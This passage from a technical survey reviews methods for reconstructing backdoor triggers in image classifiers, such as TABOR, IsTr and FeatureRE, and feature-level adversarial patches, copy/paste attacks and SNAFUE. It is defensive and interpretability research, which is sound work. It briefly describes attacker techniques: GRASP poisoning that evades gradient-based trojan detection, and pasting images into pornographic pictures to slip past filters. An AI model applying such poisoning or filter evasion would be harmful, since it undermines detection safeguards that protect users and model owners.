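Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, examined what Neural Cleanse returned when it failed. Some reconstructions were very large or scattered across the image. Others covered the object in the photograph, or covered the true trigger along with a good deal of its surroundings. TABOR keeps the mask $M$ and pattern $\Delta$, and replaces the single penalty on mask size with four terms:

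| What the term discourages | Formula |
|---|---|
| A very large trigger | $\lambda_1 E(M) + \lambda_2 E(\Delta')$ |
| A scattered trigger | $\lambda_3 s(M) + \lambda_4 s(\Delta')$ |
| A trigger that hides the main object | $\lambda_5 L\big(f(x \odot (1-M)),\, y\big)$ |
| A trigger with irrelevant surroundings | $\lambda_6 L\big(f(M \odot \Delta),\, y_t\big)$ |

Here $\Delta' = (1-M)\odot\Delta$ is the part of the pattern outside the mask, $E$ adds the L1 and L2 norms, $s$ adds the squared differences between neighbouring entries, and $L$ is the classification loss. The third term measures the loss on the photograph's true label $y$ when the trigger's area is blacked out. The last term measures the loss on the target class when the network's input is the trigger alone on a black background.

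TABOR also replaces mask size in the outlier test with a score that combines the trigger's size and smoothness with three success rates: how often the trigger fools the network, how often it does so by itself, and how often the network classifies the photograph correctly when the trigger's area is blacked out.

Guo and colleagues compared each reconstructed mask with the true one. Precision is the share of the reconstructed area that lies on the true trigger, and recall is the share of the true trigger that the reconstruction covers. For an 8 × 8 white square in the bottom right corner of traffic signs, TABOR reached a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.98, while Neural Cleanse reached 0.58 on both.

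It did much worse with a more detailed trigger, the Firefox logo. On ImageNet photographs with logos 60 to 100 pixels wide, precision was 0.77 to 0.95 but recall was only 0.04 to 0.15, so the reconstruction was mostly in the right place but covered a small fragment of the logo. Recall was 0.41 to 0.93 for plain black squares of the same sizes, so size alone can't explain the difference. The reconstructions of a Trojan Attack trigger were also less faithful, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the trigger's complexity.

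These scores compare only the masks, not the colours inside them. A perfectly placed mask filled with the wrong colours would score 1 on both measures, even if nobody could recognise it. Casper and colleagues later tested recognition more directly by showing TABOR's reconstructions to people.

TABOR's assumptions are also a poor fit for a fork. Guo and colleagues consider only geometric shapes and common symbols in the corners of an image, because they expect an attacker to avoid covering the main object. The term meant to keep this object uncovered would penalise a fork lying across the middle of the picture.

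A more basic difference concerns triggers that nobody planted. Guo and colleagues treat them as false alarms, and the TrojAI programme produced Ex-Ray, a tool to filter them out. It checks whether a reconstructed trigger changes the same internal features that distinguish the two classes in clean photographs, and dismisses the trigger if the overlap is large. This makes sense for catching an attacker, but triggers that nobody planted may be the most interesting results for someone who wants to know what a classifier has learned. Reese and colleagues call such flaws "natural" trojans, such as a network's association of cows with grass, and note that trojan detection methods can help to find them.

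### Detecting a trojan without recovering its trigger

Success at detecting a backdoor doesn't imply success at reconstructing its trigger, or vice versa. Detection only has to establish whether the network has a backdoor, or at most which class it affects, whereas reconstruction has to produce a picture of the trigger. For interpretability, a person also has to recognise what the picture shows.

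Wang and colleagues detected the Trojan Attack networks but reconstructed the wrong patterns. They had the opposite problem when they planted separate triggers for more than 8 of the 43 traffic sign classes. The search still reconstructed each trigger correctly, but the affected classes no longer stood out, so the outlier test became unreliable. When they planted nine white squares in different positions as triggers for the same class, one run found only one of them, so they had to repair the network and search again to deal with the others.

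Repair can also succeed with a poor reconstruction. The usual approach is to retrain the network on correctly labelled images that contain the reconstructed trigger. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Isolate Trigger*, report that once the affected class is known, retraining with randomly generated images as triggers brings the trojan's success rate below 30%. They say this is one reason researchers long gave little attention to precise reconstruction.

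TrojAI's results are mostly about detection. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, with acceptable results in more than half of its rounds. They scored methods by cross-entropy and by AUC, which is the probability that a trojaned network receives a higher suspicion score than a clean one. Neither measure depends on what the reconstructed trigger looks like. One method, for networks that combine images and text, searches for the visual trigger among the features that an object detector extracts instead of among pixels. It raised the AUC from 0.6 to 0.92, but it produces a list of features, not an image that a person could inspect.

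Trigger inversion assumes that the trigger is consistent and small, at least in terms of the network's features. In many trojaned networks, slightly altered versions of the trigger still work, which helps gradient ascent find it. An attacker can make this search harder with GRASP, a poisoning technique that makes the trojan more sensitive to such changes. GRASP evaded gradient-based detection without making the trojan less effective.

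Style triggers are a particular problem because repainting a photograph as a mosaic, for example, changes each image differently, whereas a mask and a pattern make the same change to every image. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that earlier methods therefore miss style triggers. Their method, FeatureRE, also constrains the network's internal features, and Reese and colleagues give its detection accuracy as 93%. UNICORN, another method from the programme, also optimises a transformation of the image, so the trigger can be, for example, a change in frequencies. Its reconstructed triggers fooled the networks 95.6% of the time on average, which is impressive but is little evidence that anyone could name the trigger.

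### What recent methods recover

Some of the work from 2025 and 2026 looks for triggers that no person could see. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) tests versions of CLIP that someone has adapted to a list of classes. For each class $c$ it searches for one change $\delta$, added to every image, that maximises the average margin

$$l_c(x+\delta) - \max_{c' \neq c} l_{c'}(x+\delta)$$

where $l_c$ is the similarity between the image and the text for class $c$. No pixel may change by more than 4/255 of its range, or about 1.6%. This can reveal that a class is suspiciously easy to reach, but even a perfect reconstruction would be invisible. *InverTune* (2025) optimises a mask and a pattern for CLIP, and reports that they can also represent triggers spread over the whole image. It uses the reconstruction to find which parts of the model to repair. Composite triggers remain difficult for Neural Cleanse and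 its extensions, according to a survey, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025).

Sun and colleagues looked more closely at the appearance of the reconstructions and found that, on face recognition networks, Neural Cleanse tends to produce a face instead of the trigger. For two such networks, the reconstructions still fooled the network 99% of the time. The same problem arises when an image for "cicada" shows the insect, because a search for anything that makes the network output a class can find an example of that class.

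IsTr inverts triggers by pushing each image away from its original class without choosing a target, which makes the search less likely to produce the target's usual features. It then restricts which pixels may change by comparing how sensitive the suspect network and a clean one are to changes at each location. For a coloured square on faces, IsTr's average pixel difference from the true trigger was 0.07, compared with 0.15 for Neural Cleanse. IsTr's difference was 0.005 for a small square on handwritten digits, but for faint stripes across the whole image it was 0.23 on digits and 0.29 on traffic signs.

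Pixel difference is an imperfect measure of resemblance. Stripes shifted by half their spacing would look the same to a person but differ at almost every pixel. Sun and colleagues couldn't compute pixel difference for one of the triggers, a smile, because a smile has no fixed pattern. The only measurement for the smile is the rate at which the reconstruction fools the network, which was 99% for both IsTr and Neural Cleanse. It's unfortunate that there is so little data on the smile, since it is much closer to the fork than a white square is.

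Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, try to name the object used as the trigger. They first reconstruct a rough pattern, penalising its size and total variation. They then compare it with pictures of hats, sunglasses and other accessories, find the position and size at which each fits best, and paste each one onto clean photographs to see how often it fools the network. The output is a ranked list of real objects.

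They trained 50 networks, each with one accessory as its trigger. An object of the right type and colour appeared among the top five for 74% of the networks, compared with 56% for a search that tried every object in many positions. After they added 101 unrelated objects to the collection, the figures fell to 68% and 38%. The rough pattern therefore carries useful information even when it doesn't look like a recognisable object.

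When the trigger was a combination of two objects, the method identified it for only two of ten networks, although the combinations it chose fooled them 89% of the time on average. Some of these mismatches may be real triggers that the networks learned, because a network trained to respond to one red hat may also respond to other red things. The method can suggest only objects that are in its collection. FEUD, an entry in the 2024 competition, instead reconstructs the trigger and uses a diffusion model to make it recognisable.

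## Robust feature-level adversaries

Casper and colleagues introduced robust feature-level adversaries in 2021. They put an image generator inside the search, so the generator draws every patch that the optimiser tries, whereas FEUD makes its reconstruction recognisable after the search has finished. They wanted features that a person could describe and that would work across many pictures and viewing conditions. One of their inspirations was the ringlet butterfly, whose wings have eye-like markings that stun predators. The markings are easy to describe, and they work on different predators, against different backgrounds and from different angles.

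### Searching inside BigGAN

The generator is BigGAN, a generative adversarial network that learned to draw the classes of ImageNet. It passes a random vector $z$ and a class through a series of blocks, each of which outputs a grid of activations with many channels, and its last layers turn the final grid into a picture. Let $G_1$ be the part of BigGAN up to a chosen block and $G_2$ the rest, so that an ordinary BigGAN picture is $G_2(G_1(z))$. The attack leaves BigGAN's weights alone and searches for a change $\delta$ to the activations in between:

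$$p = G_2\big(G_1(z) + \delta\big)$$

Here $p$ is the patch. During training, $G_2$ learned to turn activations into the edges, colours and textures of photographs, so changing a number in $\delta$ usually alters a shape or an object across many pixels rather than the colour of a single pixel. Casper and colleagues made two patches to change a ResNet-50's classification from "bee" to "fly", one by optimising pixels and one by optimising $\delta$. The first consisted of fine patterns with no coherent objects, while the second showed coloured circles.

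BigGAN is a looser prior here than in ordinary use because the change $\delta$ can push the activations to values that $G_1$ never produces. $G_2$ may then generate something that no photograph contains. This is useful if the feature that fools the network is odd, such as circles that belong to no object, but the generator alone does not guarantee a realistic patch.

### The loss and its penalties

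The search solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[L_{\text{x-ent}}\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\, y_{\text{targ}}\big) + L_{\text{reg}}\big(A(x,\delta,t,l)\big)\Big]$$

where $x$ is a source image, $t$ a random transformation, $l$ a random position, $A$ the function that produces the altered image, $C$ the classifier under study and $y_{\text{targ}}$ the target class. The first term is the cross-entropy loss for the target class. For patches, the transformations are changes of colour, blurring, added noise, rotation and changes of perspective, which imitate the conditions a printed patch would meet.

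The second term always includes a penalty on total variation. For what Casper and colleagues call "disguised" attacks, it has three more parts:

$$L_{\text{reg}}(a) = \lambda_1 TV(a) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{logistic}}\big[D(P(a))\big] + \lambda_3 H\big[C'(P(a))\big] - \lambda_4 L_{\text{x-ent}}\big[C'(P(a)),\, y_{\text{targ}}\big]$$

Here $P(a)$ is the patch cut out of the altered image $a$ and resized, $D$ is BigGAN's discriminator, $C'$ is an auxiliary classifier and $H$ is the entropy of its output. The disguise is there to teach people which realistic features might cause a mistake, not to fool them. Each part of the penalty closes off an easy solution that the other parts would allow:

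| Part of the penalty | What it favours | What the search can return without it |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Smooth images | Fine speckle |
| Discriminator loss | Images that the discriminator rates as real | Coherent shapes that look artificial |
| Entropy | Images that clearly belong to one class | A vague texture that resembles nothing in particular |
| Minus the cross-entropy for the target | Images of anything except the target class | A picture of the target class |

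Suppose a patch has to make the network output "pufferfish". If $C'$ gives the patch a 95% probability of being one class and spreads the rest evenly over the other 999, the entropy is about 0.54, compared with 6.9 when all 1,000 classes are equally likely. The entropy is the same whether the favoured class is "crane" or "pufferfish". The last part of the penalty distinguishes them, because the cross-entropy for "pufferfish" is 9.9 when the patch looks like a crane and only 0.05 when it looks like a pufferfish. This part matters most for finding a trigger, since the easiest way to make the network output a class is usually to draw a member of that class.

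The disguise term also conflicts with the attack, because the same patch has to raise the probability of "pufferfish" when it is part of a photograph and lower it when it fills the whole image. The balance between these aims depends heavily on $\lambda_4$. Once the attack works, raising the target's probability from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the loss by only 0.1. Each tenfold reduction in the target's probability for the patch alone, such as from 0.01 to 0.001, lowers the loss by 2.3 times $\lambda_4$, however small that probability already is. With too large a $\lambda_4$, the search would therefore keep improving the disguise at the expense of the attack.

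Casper and colleagues got more easily interpretable patches when they used ResNet-50s trained to resist adversarial examples as auxiliary classifiers. This probably helped because faint noise could make an ordinary classifier, used as $C'$, output "crane" for a patch that still looks like a pufferfish to a person. BigGAN's discriminator normally judges whether a picture is a realistic example of a given class, so they also had to adapt it. They gave it equal weights on all classes so that it would judge realism without favouring any particular object.

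### Patches, regions and generalised patches

Casper and colleagues put the feature into a picture in three ways. They generally had the most success with patch attacks, in which a square generated by BigGAN covers a sixteenth of a natural image.

A region attack starts from a complete image generated by BigGAN. At one layer of the generator, the method picks a square of positions at random and replaces the activations of every channel there with learned values. The square stays in the same place throughout the search. The later layers run as usual and blend the altered area with its surroundings, so the feature can become part of the scene instead of lying on top of it. Because the background also comes from BigGAN, a region attack is less direct evidence about how the vision network handles photographs.

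A generalised patch is a piece of any shape cut out of a region attack:

1. Compare the picture before and after the region attack, and take the absolute difference at each pixel.
2. Smooth these differences with a Gaussian filter.
3. Make a mask that keeps the tenth of the pixels with the largest smoothed differences.
4. Use the mask to cut the feature out of the altered picture, and paste it anywhere in another image.

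Without the smoothing, the mask could break up into isolated specks. Its size is fixed in advance, at about 6,550 pixels for a 256-by-256 image, so it can cut off part of a large feature or include some of the background around a small one.

For regions and generalised patches, Casper and colleagues used only blurring and horizontal flips as transformations, and added a penalty on how different the altered picture looks from the original. They also tried "channel" attacks, which alter a quarter of the channels at every position and so changed the texture of the whole picture. They could fool the network on a single image very easily this way, but they struggled to make one change that worked for images of every class, and settled for changes that worked across a single source class. A texture change across the whole picture is closer to a style trigger than any patch is, so this difficulty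 suggests that style triggers may be hard to recover.

### Seven variants compared

To find out which parts of the method matter, Casper and colleagues compared seven versions of the patch attack. One was the full method. Three each dropped one disguise term, and another dropped all three terms. The remaining two optimised pixels instead of BigGAN's activations, one with all the disguise terms and one with none. The latter is essentially Brown and colleagues' adversarial patch. All seven versions kept the total variation penalty and the random transformations, and started from an image generated by BigGAN.

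For each version, they made patches for randomly chosen target classes until they had 250 that the network did not classify as the target when shown the patch alone. They then pasted each patch into 100 source images and averaged the network's confidence in the target class. The plain pixel patches were the least effective of the seven versions and had the third-lowest rate of successful disguise. Among the other six, some were better disguised but less effective. Results varied widely within every version, largely because some target classes are much easier to reach than others.

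The pixel patches did worst, which is surprising because a pixel search can reach every patch that BigGAN can draw and many more. The best possible pixel patch must therefore be at least as good as the best generated one. BigGAN may make good patches easier to find, much as rescaled Fourier coefficients do in feature visualisation. Selection may also have contributed, because Casper and colleagues discarded every patch that the network recognised as the target class. In versions without disguise terms, the discarded patches may well have been the strongest. BigGAN can't explain why the plain pixel patches also did worse than the pixel patches with disguise terms, since neither version used a generator. The comparison is therefore better evidence about disguised patches, which are the useful ones for finding a trigger, than about which attack is strongest overall.

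The researchers also estimated how realistic each patch was by measuring how confidently another network, Inception-v3, assigned it to a class. The full method and the version without the discriminator term scored best. This suggests that the discriminator adds little, although the measure favours versions with the entropy term, which rewards patches that are classified confidently. Casper and colleagues had the impression that the full method produced the best disguises. Some of the pixel patches still faintly resembled the BigGAN images they had started from, but they contained more fine patterns and fewer coherent objects.

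Ordinary pictures of the target class made very poor patches. When Casper and colleagues shrank photographs of the target class to the size of a patch and pasted them in, the network's mean confidence in that class was 0.0024. Squares cut from the centre of such photographs gave 0.0018. Spreading the probability evenly over all 1,000 classes would give 0.001. A successful patch therefore has a much stronger effect than a typical example of its target class. This makes patches a sensitive way to find weaknesses, but a real example of the object a person recognises in a patch may be far less effective.

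### Printed patches and other networks

Casper and colleagues also tested whether the patches would still work when printed. They made 100 new patches with the full method, printed the ten with the highest mean confidence in the target class, and photographed each one next to nine objects, including a banana, a backpack and a toaster. The network classified every object correctly when there was no patch. Across the 90 photographs with a patch, its mean confidence in the target class was 0.312, with a standard deviation of 0.318. The mean dropped by less than half compared with the digital versions.

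This is a good result for a feature that has to survive printing, photography and new lighting, and it suggests that the patches probably do not depend on exact pixel values. But success was very uneven, with a standard deviation larger than the mean. The ten patches were also the best of a hundred, and the 90 photographs are not independent because each patch and each object appears in several of them.

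Patches can also work on a network the optimiser never had access to. Casper and colleagues optimised patches against a group of seven other networks and then tested them on a ResNet-50. Many failed, but a sizeable fraction gave a mean confidence above 0.1. A patch that transfers in this way probably relies on a feature that many networks share, so it is less informative about the peculiarities of any one network, including a planted trigger.

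Training on these attacks can also make a network more resistant to them. For five pairs of similar classes, such as lions and tigers, Casper and colleagues trained the network on 1,024 images, half of them with adversarial features. Both classes had equally many altered images, so the presence of a patch did not indicate the right answer. Accuracy at telling the two classes apart rose by an average of 60 percentage points for patches and 32 for regions. This training does not guarantee resistance to other kinds of attack.

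### What turns a bee into a fly

The loss is averaged over source images that the investigator chooses. If the images come from every class, the search looks for a feature that makes the network classify any image as a fly. If they all show bees, it looks for a feature that makes the network classify a bee as a fly, and this feature can look very different from a fly.

Suppose "bee" and "fly" are the only classes with a real chance. The probability of "fly" is then

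$$P_{\text{fly}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(S_{\text{fly}}-S_{\text{bee}})}}$$

so only the difference between the two logits matters. Say that a photograph of a bee gives "bee" a logit of 10 and "fly" a logit of 7, which makes the probability of "fly" about 5%. A patch showing transparent wings raises both logits by 4 and leaves the probability at 5%. A patch showing coloured circles raises "fly" by only 1 but lowers "bee" by 3, and the probability jumps to 73%. Feature visualisation of the "fly" logit would favour the wings, since they raise it more, while a search over photographs of bees would choose the circles. The numbers are invented, but they show why two similar classes are a hard case for feature visualisation. Most of what raises one logit also raises the other.

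Casper and colleagues checked this by producing ordinary visualisations of both classes in each of their pairs. Their feature-level attacks had suggested that adding a blue object would make the network classify an Indian elephant as an African one, but the "African elephant" visualisations had no more blue in them than the "Indian elephant" ones. The coloured circles had suggested a traffic light, and pasting one into an image of a bee did make the network classify it as a fly, but the "fly" visualisations showed only limited signs of anything like a traffic light. These results fit the arithmetic, but the comparison covers only four pairs of classes, with six visualisations per class, and the people judging the images already knew which features to look for.

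Choosing the source images doesn't especially help to find features that belong to the target class itself. Feature-level attacks produced barber-pole stripes for "barbershop" and a particular type of skin for "bikini", which is a harmful association. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that feature visualisation could have found both.

Some planted triggers work only on one source class, so whether a search finds them can depend on which images it uses. In *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023), a green star makes the network classify wallets as orangutans but does not affect other objects. If the source images come from all 1,000 classes, only about one in a thousand shows a wallet, so the star hardly changes the average over the images. The researchers therefore supplied images of the right source class to every method that could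 use them. An investigator with no particular suspicion would have to choose among 999,000 combinations of source and target.

### Fine-tuning the generator

The original method needs a new search for every patch. In 2023, Casper and colleagues introduced a version that changes BigGAN's weights $\theta$ instead, known as RFLA-Gen. With the same notation, and with $G_\theta(z)$ for the patch that the generator draws from the random vector $z$, the search becomes

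$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z,x,t,l}\Big[L_{\text{x-ent}}\big(C(A(x,G_\theta(z),t,l)),\, y_{\text{targ}}\big) + L_{\text{reg}}\Big]$$

The loss now also averages over random vectors, so the result is a distribution of patches. After one round of fine-tuning, each new patch takes only one run of the generator, so producing many and keeping the best takes little compute. The patches also look different from those of the original method, so a person can get different hints about the same trigger from the two methods.

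However, averaging the loss over $z$ does not reward variety. The average can never be lower than the loss of the single best patch, so a generator that produced that patch for every $z$ would be optimal. Variety presumably survives because fine-tuning starts from a BigGAN that produces many different images and stops long before reaching such an optimum. Fine-tuning also weakens the prior, because it gradually overwrites what the generator's layers learned from photographs, which the original method leaves intact.

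### Screening, disguise and what BigGAN can draw

Both versions produce many failures. In the instructions for their code, Casper and colleagues say that a user can start making attacks in less than ten minutes, but warn that success varies and advise always running several trials. If one run in ten gives a useful patch, ten runs still have a 35% chance of giving none. Each added requirement, such as working on every source image, surviving transformations or being disguised, lowers the attacks' success rate and slows the search. The original project took less than 400 hours of computing, mostly on graphics cards that were already old, so this amount of computing is manageable for a study of one network.

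The more serious problem is choosing which patches to keep. In the 2023 experiments, the researchers made 100 images with each method and kept the ten with the lowest loss. That rule selects patches that work well on the network, but it might discard the one that a person would have recognised as a fork.

Disguise can also fail in a way that the loss does not reveal. One of the patches for "pufferfish" plainly shows a crane, and the network classifies it as a crane when the patch fills the whole image. But its colours and patterns also resemble a pufferfish. Casper and colleagues suggest that shrinking the patch makes the fine details of the crane less prominent, so that the pufferfish pattern dominates. If so, someone who concluded that cranes make the network output "pufferfish" would be wrong. They add that the disguise is usually much more prominent than the target, and that traces of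 a pufferfish are far easier to notice once you know to look for them. Both points are fair, but the network could still be responding to traces of the target that nobody notices.

The disguise terms may also remove useful features. When the source and target are two kinds of elephant, a feature that distinguishes them may well look like part of an elephant, and the last part of the penalty would discourage it. Casper and colleagues left the disguise terms out of the attacks that they later tested with natural objects. They also dropped the discriminator and the auxiliary classifiers when they made patches for SNAFUE, their later automated search for natural images that fool a network. For those patches, they perturbed BigGAN's inputs as well as its activations.

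Finally, the search can return only what BigGAN can generate. The researchers deliberately chose natural-feature triggers, including the fork, from outside ImageNet's classes, so BigGAN has no class for forks. It may still have learned something like tines from photographs of meals, and altering its activations or weights might make it generate them, but the prior does not help the search find them.

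### Have newer generators replaced BigGAN?

Much of the work on adversarial images now uses diffusion models. Stephen Casper, in a podcast interview with Filan (2023), already described them as the state of the art for adversarial features, because they are good at flexible image editing and their features are easier to interpret. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, lists several diffusion-based attacks on object detectors. One alters a diffusion model's latent and averages over transformations so that the patch can be printed. This is close to the original feature-level method, but with a newer generator. *TRAIL* (2025) updates a diffusion model's weights to suit the attack, much as RFLA-Gen does with BigGAN, but its purpose is to alter a given image so that the change also fools other networks.

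These methods aim to defeat a network rather than help people understand it, and a better generator does not necessarily make them more effective even at that. *SCOOTER* (2025), a study in which people evaluate adversarial images, hypothesised that three diffusion-based attacks would outperform attacks that change colours, and describes that hypothesis as naive.

Work on explaining classifiers, such as DEXTER, has also moved to diffusion models. *LINE* (2026), which uses a language model to describe neurons, compares its method with DEXTER and another diffusion-based method. But DEXTER looks for images that activate a class or a neuron by themselves, and does not test a feature inside photographs of something else. BigGAN has stayed in use longer for making patches that do test this. RFLA-Gen2, which set the record in the 2024 competition that Casper and colleagues organised, still fine-tunes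 it.

The amount of computation required may be part of the reason. BigGAN generates a patch in one pass, while a diffusion model needs many. For SNAFUE, Casper and colleagues optimised each patch over 64 batches of images. A diffusion model that takes 50 steps to generate a patch would need 3,200 passes for the same number of updates, and the gradient would have to pass back through all of them. Older generators can also be easier to control. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) notes that diffusion models have outperformed generative adversarial networks at producing images, but describes one of StyleGAN2's internal spaces as highly disentangled, meaning that separate numbers tend to control separate attributes.

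Replacing BigGAN with a text-to-image diffusion model would probably help most with triggers outside ImageNet's classes, such as a fork, which a diffusion model could draw easily, though someone would still have to check the result.

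## Checking an interpretation by pasting natural images

A patch that plainly shows a fork may still fool the classifier through a faint pattern that nobody notices, and inspecting the patch more closely can't rule this out. Casper and colleagues therefore name the object that the patch seems to show, paste an ordinary photograph of it into other pictures, and check whether the classifier's answer changes. When it does, they call this a copy/paste attack. The optimiser never altered the photograph, so it can't have hidden a pattern there.

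### How the test works

The investigator makes several feature-level patches for one source class and one target class, and looks for a motif that they share. Casper and colleagues did this by eye. The investigator then thinks of a real object with that motif and collects photographs of it. If $o$ is such a photograph and $A(o,x,l)$ is the source image $x$ with $o$ pasted at location $l$, a simple measure of the object's effect is

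$$E(o) = \operatorname{average}_{x,l}\big[P_{\text{target}}(A(o,x,l)) - P_{\text{target}}(x)\big]$$

Anything pasted into a photograph of a bee may cover part of the bee, which can lower the "bee" logit below that of a similar class, so a positive effect is not enough by itself to confirm an interpretation. A good control is to paste photographs of unrelated objects at the same size and in the same places. If traffic lights raise the probability of "fly" by 25 percentage points and unrelated objects raise it by 7, only the remaining 18 points are evidence about traffic lights.

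Ordinary photographs make weak patches, so a test may fail either because the description is wrong or because the natural example is too weak.

The attacks have a precedent outside research. People have inserted other images into pornographic pictures to get them past automatic filters.

### Bees, traffic lights and elephants

The coloured circles in the patches for turning bees into flies had suggested a traffic light. Pasting a photograph of a traffic light into one bee image changed the classification from 55% "bee" to 97% "fly". The change is large, even though the initial confidence was not very high. "Fly" had a probability of at most 45% before the insertion, and "bee" had at most 3% after it, so the logit for "fly" must have risen by at least 3.6 relative to the logit for "bee".

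The published examples are a favourable selection, because Casper and colleagues allowed themselves ten natural patches for each attack and displayed the six source images, out of 50, in which the target's probability rose most. If the changes were normally distributed with a mean of zero, the best six of 50 would still average about 1.6 standard deviations above zero. The examples therefore show that the network can make this mistake, but not how often it does. It would also help to know how many of the ten photographs worked, because if only one did, the cause might be something peculiar to that photograph. Casper and colleagues describe the evaluation as a proof of concept.

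They also tried to make the network classify traffic lights as flies, but the pasted images did not produce the intended class. So even when a motif in a patch looks meaningful, a real object may not have the same effect.

The test also confirmed that the blue object could make the network classify an Indian elephant as an African one. The ordinary visualisations of each class, also called class impressions, had shown little or no sign of either object.

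A stronger baseline would be an image that maximises the difference $S_{\text{African}} - S_{\text{Indian}}$, because features that raise both logits equally would cancel out. Carter and colleagues had already made this kind of comparison in *Activation Atlas* (2019), where they collected many visual features and compared those the network assigned to one class with those it assigned to another. This led them to successful copy/paste attacks. The class impressions are therefore a fairly weak test of what feature visualisation can do for related classes.

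### SNAFUE: automating the search

In all this work, a person had to look at the synthetic images, think of an object and find photographs of it. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated these steps. Their method is called SNAFUE, for Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings, and works as follows:

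1. Train 30 synthetic feature-level patches for a source class and a target class, and keep the ten that fool the network best.
2. Run each of the ten through the network by itself and record the activations just before the final layer. This list of numbers is the patch's embedding.
3. Compute embeddings for a large collection of natural images in the same way.
4. Weight the embeddings of the synthetic patches, then compute the cosine similarity between each of them and each natural image.
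5. Discard natural images for which the target is among the network's ten most probable classes. Of the rest, keep the 300 that are most similar to any synthetic patch.
6. Paste each of the 300 at random positions into 50 photographs of the source class, and keep the ten that raise the target's probability most.

The paper reports a collection of 265,457 images of objects, scenes, surfaces and textures, although the sources it lists add up to 245,457. Pasting all of them into 50 photographs would take about 13 million runs of the network for each pair of classes, while pasting only 300 takes 15,000. The embeddings of the natural images also need to be computed only once. Most of the remaining computation goes into training the synthetic patches.

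It makes sense to compare images by their embeddings because the logits are weighted sums of these activations, plus constants, so two images with the same embedding get the same logits. But this holds only when each image fills the frame. A small copy pasted into another photograph may have a different effect, so the last step tests the candidates directly.

The weighting in step 4 has two parts. One reduces the influence of activations that vary a lot among the ten synthetic patches. If activation $j$ has mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ across them, its weight is essentially

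$$w_j = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\sigma_j}{\mu_j}\right)$$

Suppose an activation is 4 for eight of the patches and 0 for the other two. Its mean is 3.2 and its standard deviation is about 1.7, which gives a weight of 0.47. If it is 4 for five patches and 0 for the other five, the standard deviation exceeds the mean and the weight is 0. So if half the patches show circles and half show stripes, the comparison ignores any activation that only the circles or only the stripes excite. SNAFUE relies on features that most of the patches share, so it can miss a weakness that only some of them reveal.

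The other part multiplies each patch's whole embedding by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the patch fooled the network. This probably has less effect than intended, because cosine similarity does not depend on a vector's length. Unless the code handles this differently, the step only removes the least effective patch, whose multiplier is 0.

### What SNAFUE found

Casper and colleagues first tried to reproduce every successful copy/paste attack on an ImageNet classifier that they knew of. SNAFUE found working natural patches for all nine of these attacks, which came from three earlier projects. In most cases the patches had features similar to those people had found by hand, and some showed features that nobody had reported. This is good evidence that the automated search can replace the manual one, at least where a natural patch is known to exist.

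They then ran a much larger search on a ResNet-18. They paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet source classes with the five target classes that the network most often confused it with. They tested ten natural patches for each of these 5,000 pairs, or 50,000 in all. A patch's success rate was how much adding it increased the share of source images that the network assigned to the target class.

| Experiment | Natural patches tested | At least 50% successful |
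|---|---|---|
| Similar classes, patches from SNAFUE | 50,000 | 3,451 (6.9%) |
| Similar classes, patches cut from the centre of target-class photographs | Same screening ratio | 10.4% |
| Clothing as source, traffic objects as target, patches from SNAFUE | 1,000 | 1 (0.1%) |

The control in the middle row did better than SNAFUE, but it had an easier task because it pasted in photographs of the target class, whereas SNAFUE excludes images that the network associates with the target. The 10.4% is best read as a benchmark for how easily the network changes its answer when part of the picture shows the target. A more informative control would put random photographs of other things through the same final screening, because choosing the best ten of 300 raises the success rate even if the embeddings are useless.

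For 963 of the 5,000 pairs, the best natural patch fooled the network on at least half of the source images. For all but one pair, at least one patch fooled it on at least one image, but this is easy to achieve with ten patches and 50 images per pair.

The network tends to classify a picture of an envelope as a carton when a cat is pasted into it, and a bicycle built for two as a tricycle when a young child is pasted in. Casper and colleagues attribute these errors to biases in the training photographs, which seems likely, since people often photograph cats in boxes and children on tricycles. More strangely, the network associates black-and-white birds with killer whales, parallel lines with spatulas, and red or orange cars with fiddler crabs. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network represents both things in each pair in the same way, but the experiment doesn't test this directly.

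The search between clothing and traffic objects was meant to resemble a real danger, a vehicle failing to detect a pedestrian. It covered ten kinds of clothing and ten traffic-related targets, such as streetcars and traffic lights. The synthetic patches usually fooled the network on more than half the source images. Only one natural patch in 1,000 did, though just over half fooled it at least once. Casper and colleagues can't tell whether SNAFUE missed better patches or whether few exist. If few exist, the synthetic patches probably work through something that ordinary objects rarely contain, a possibility the copy/paste test is meant to expose.

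A 50% threshold can also be too strict for a feature that matters. The planted fork trigger works on only about 31% of validation images, so a photograph of a fork could fall below the threshold even though "fork" is the right answer.

SNAFUE still needs a person to say what the ten images have in common. Casper and colleagues tried to automate this step by captioning each image with a model called BLIP and asking ChatGPT (version 3.5) to summarise the captions. ChatGPT named the cats and the children correctly, but it described the black-and-white birds only as birds and found no common theme in the parallel lines. Because it received only the captions, it could not identify anything that BLIP had left out.

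### How SNAFUE fails

The simplest way for SNAFUE to fail is for its image collection to lack the relevant feature, for example by having no photographs of forks. Every other dataset search has the same weakness.

SNAFUE can also miss a feature that is in the collection. Casper and colleagues tested this on a network with four planted patch triggers by adding the exact triggers to the candidates. SNAFUE returned the true trigger among its ten final images in only two of the four cases. The sample is small, but the result is discouraging because the right answers were among the candidates. The filter in step 5 may be partly responsible. A trigger that works in any picture might also make the network output the target class when it fills the frame, and the filter would then discard it as a picture of the target. SNAFUE may also have lost a trigger because the trigger's embedding was not similar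 enough to those of the synthetic patches. Similar-looking images can still point a person towards the trigger, and SNAFUE was among the better methods for helping people name planted triggers.

The opposite problem occurs when pictures resembling the target pass the filter. For an attack meant to make the network classify hippopotamuses as Indian elephants, SNAFUE returned pictures of African elephants. These fool the network, but an investigator learns very little from them.

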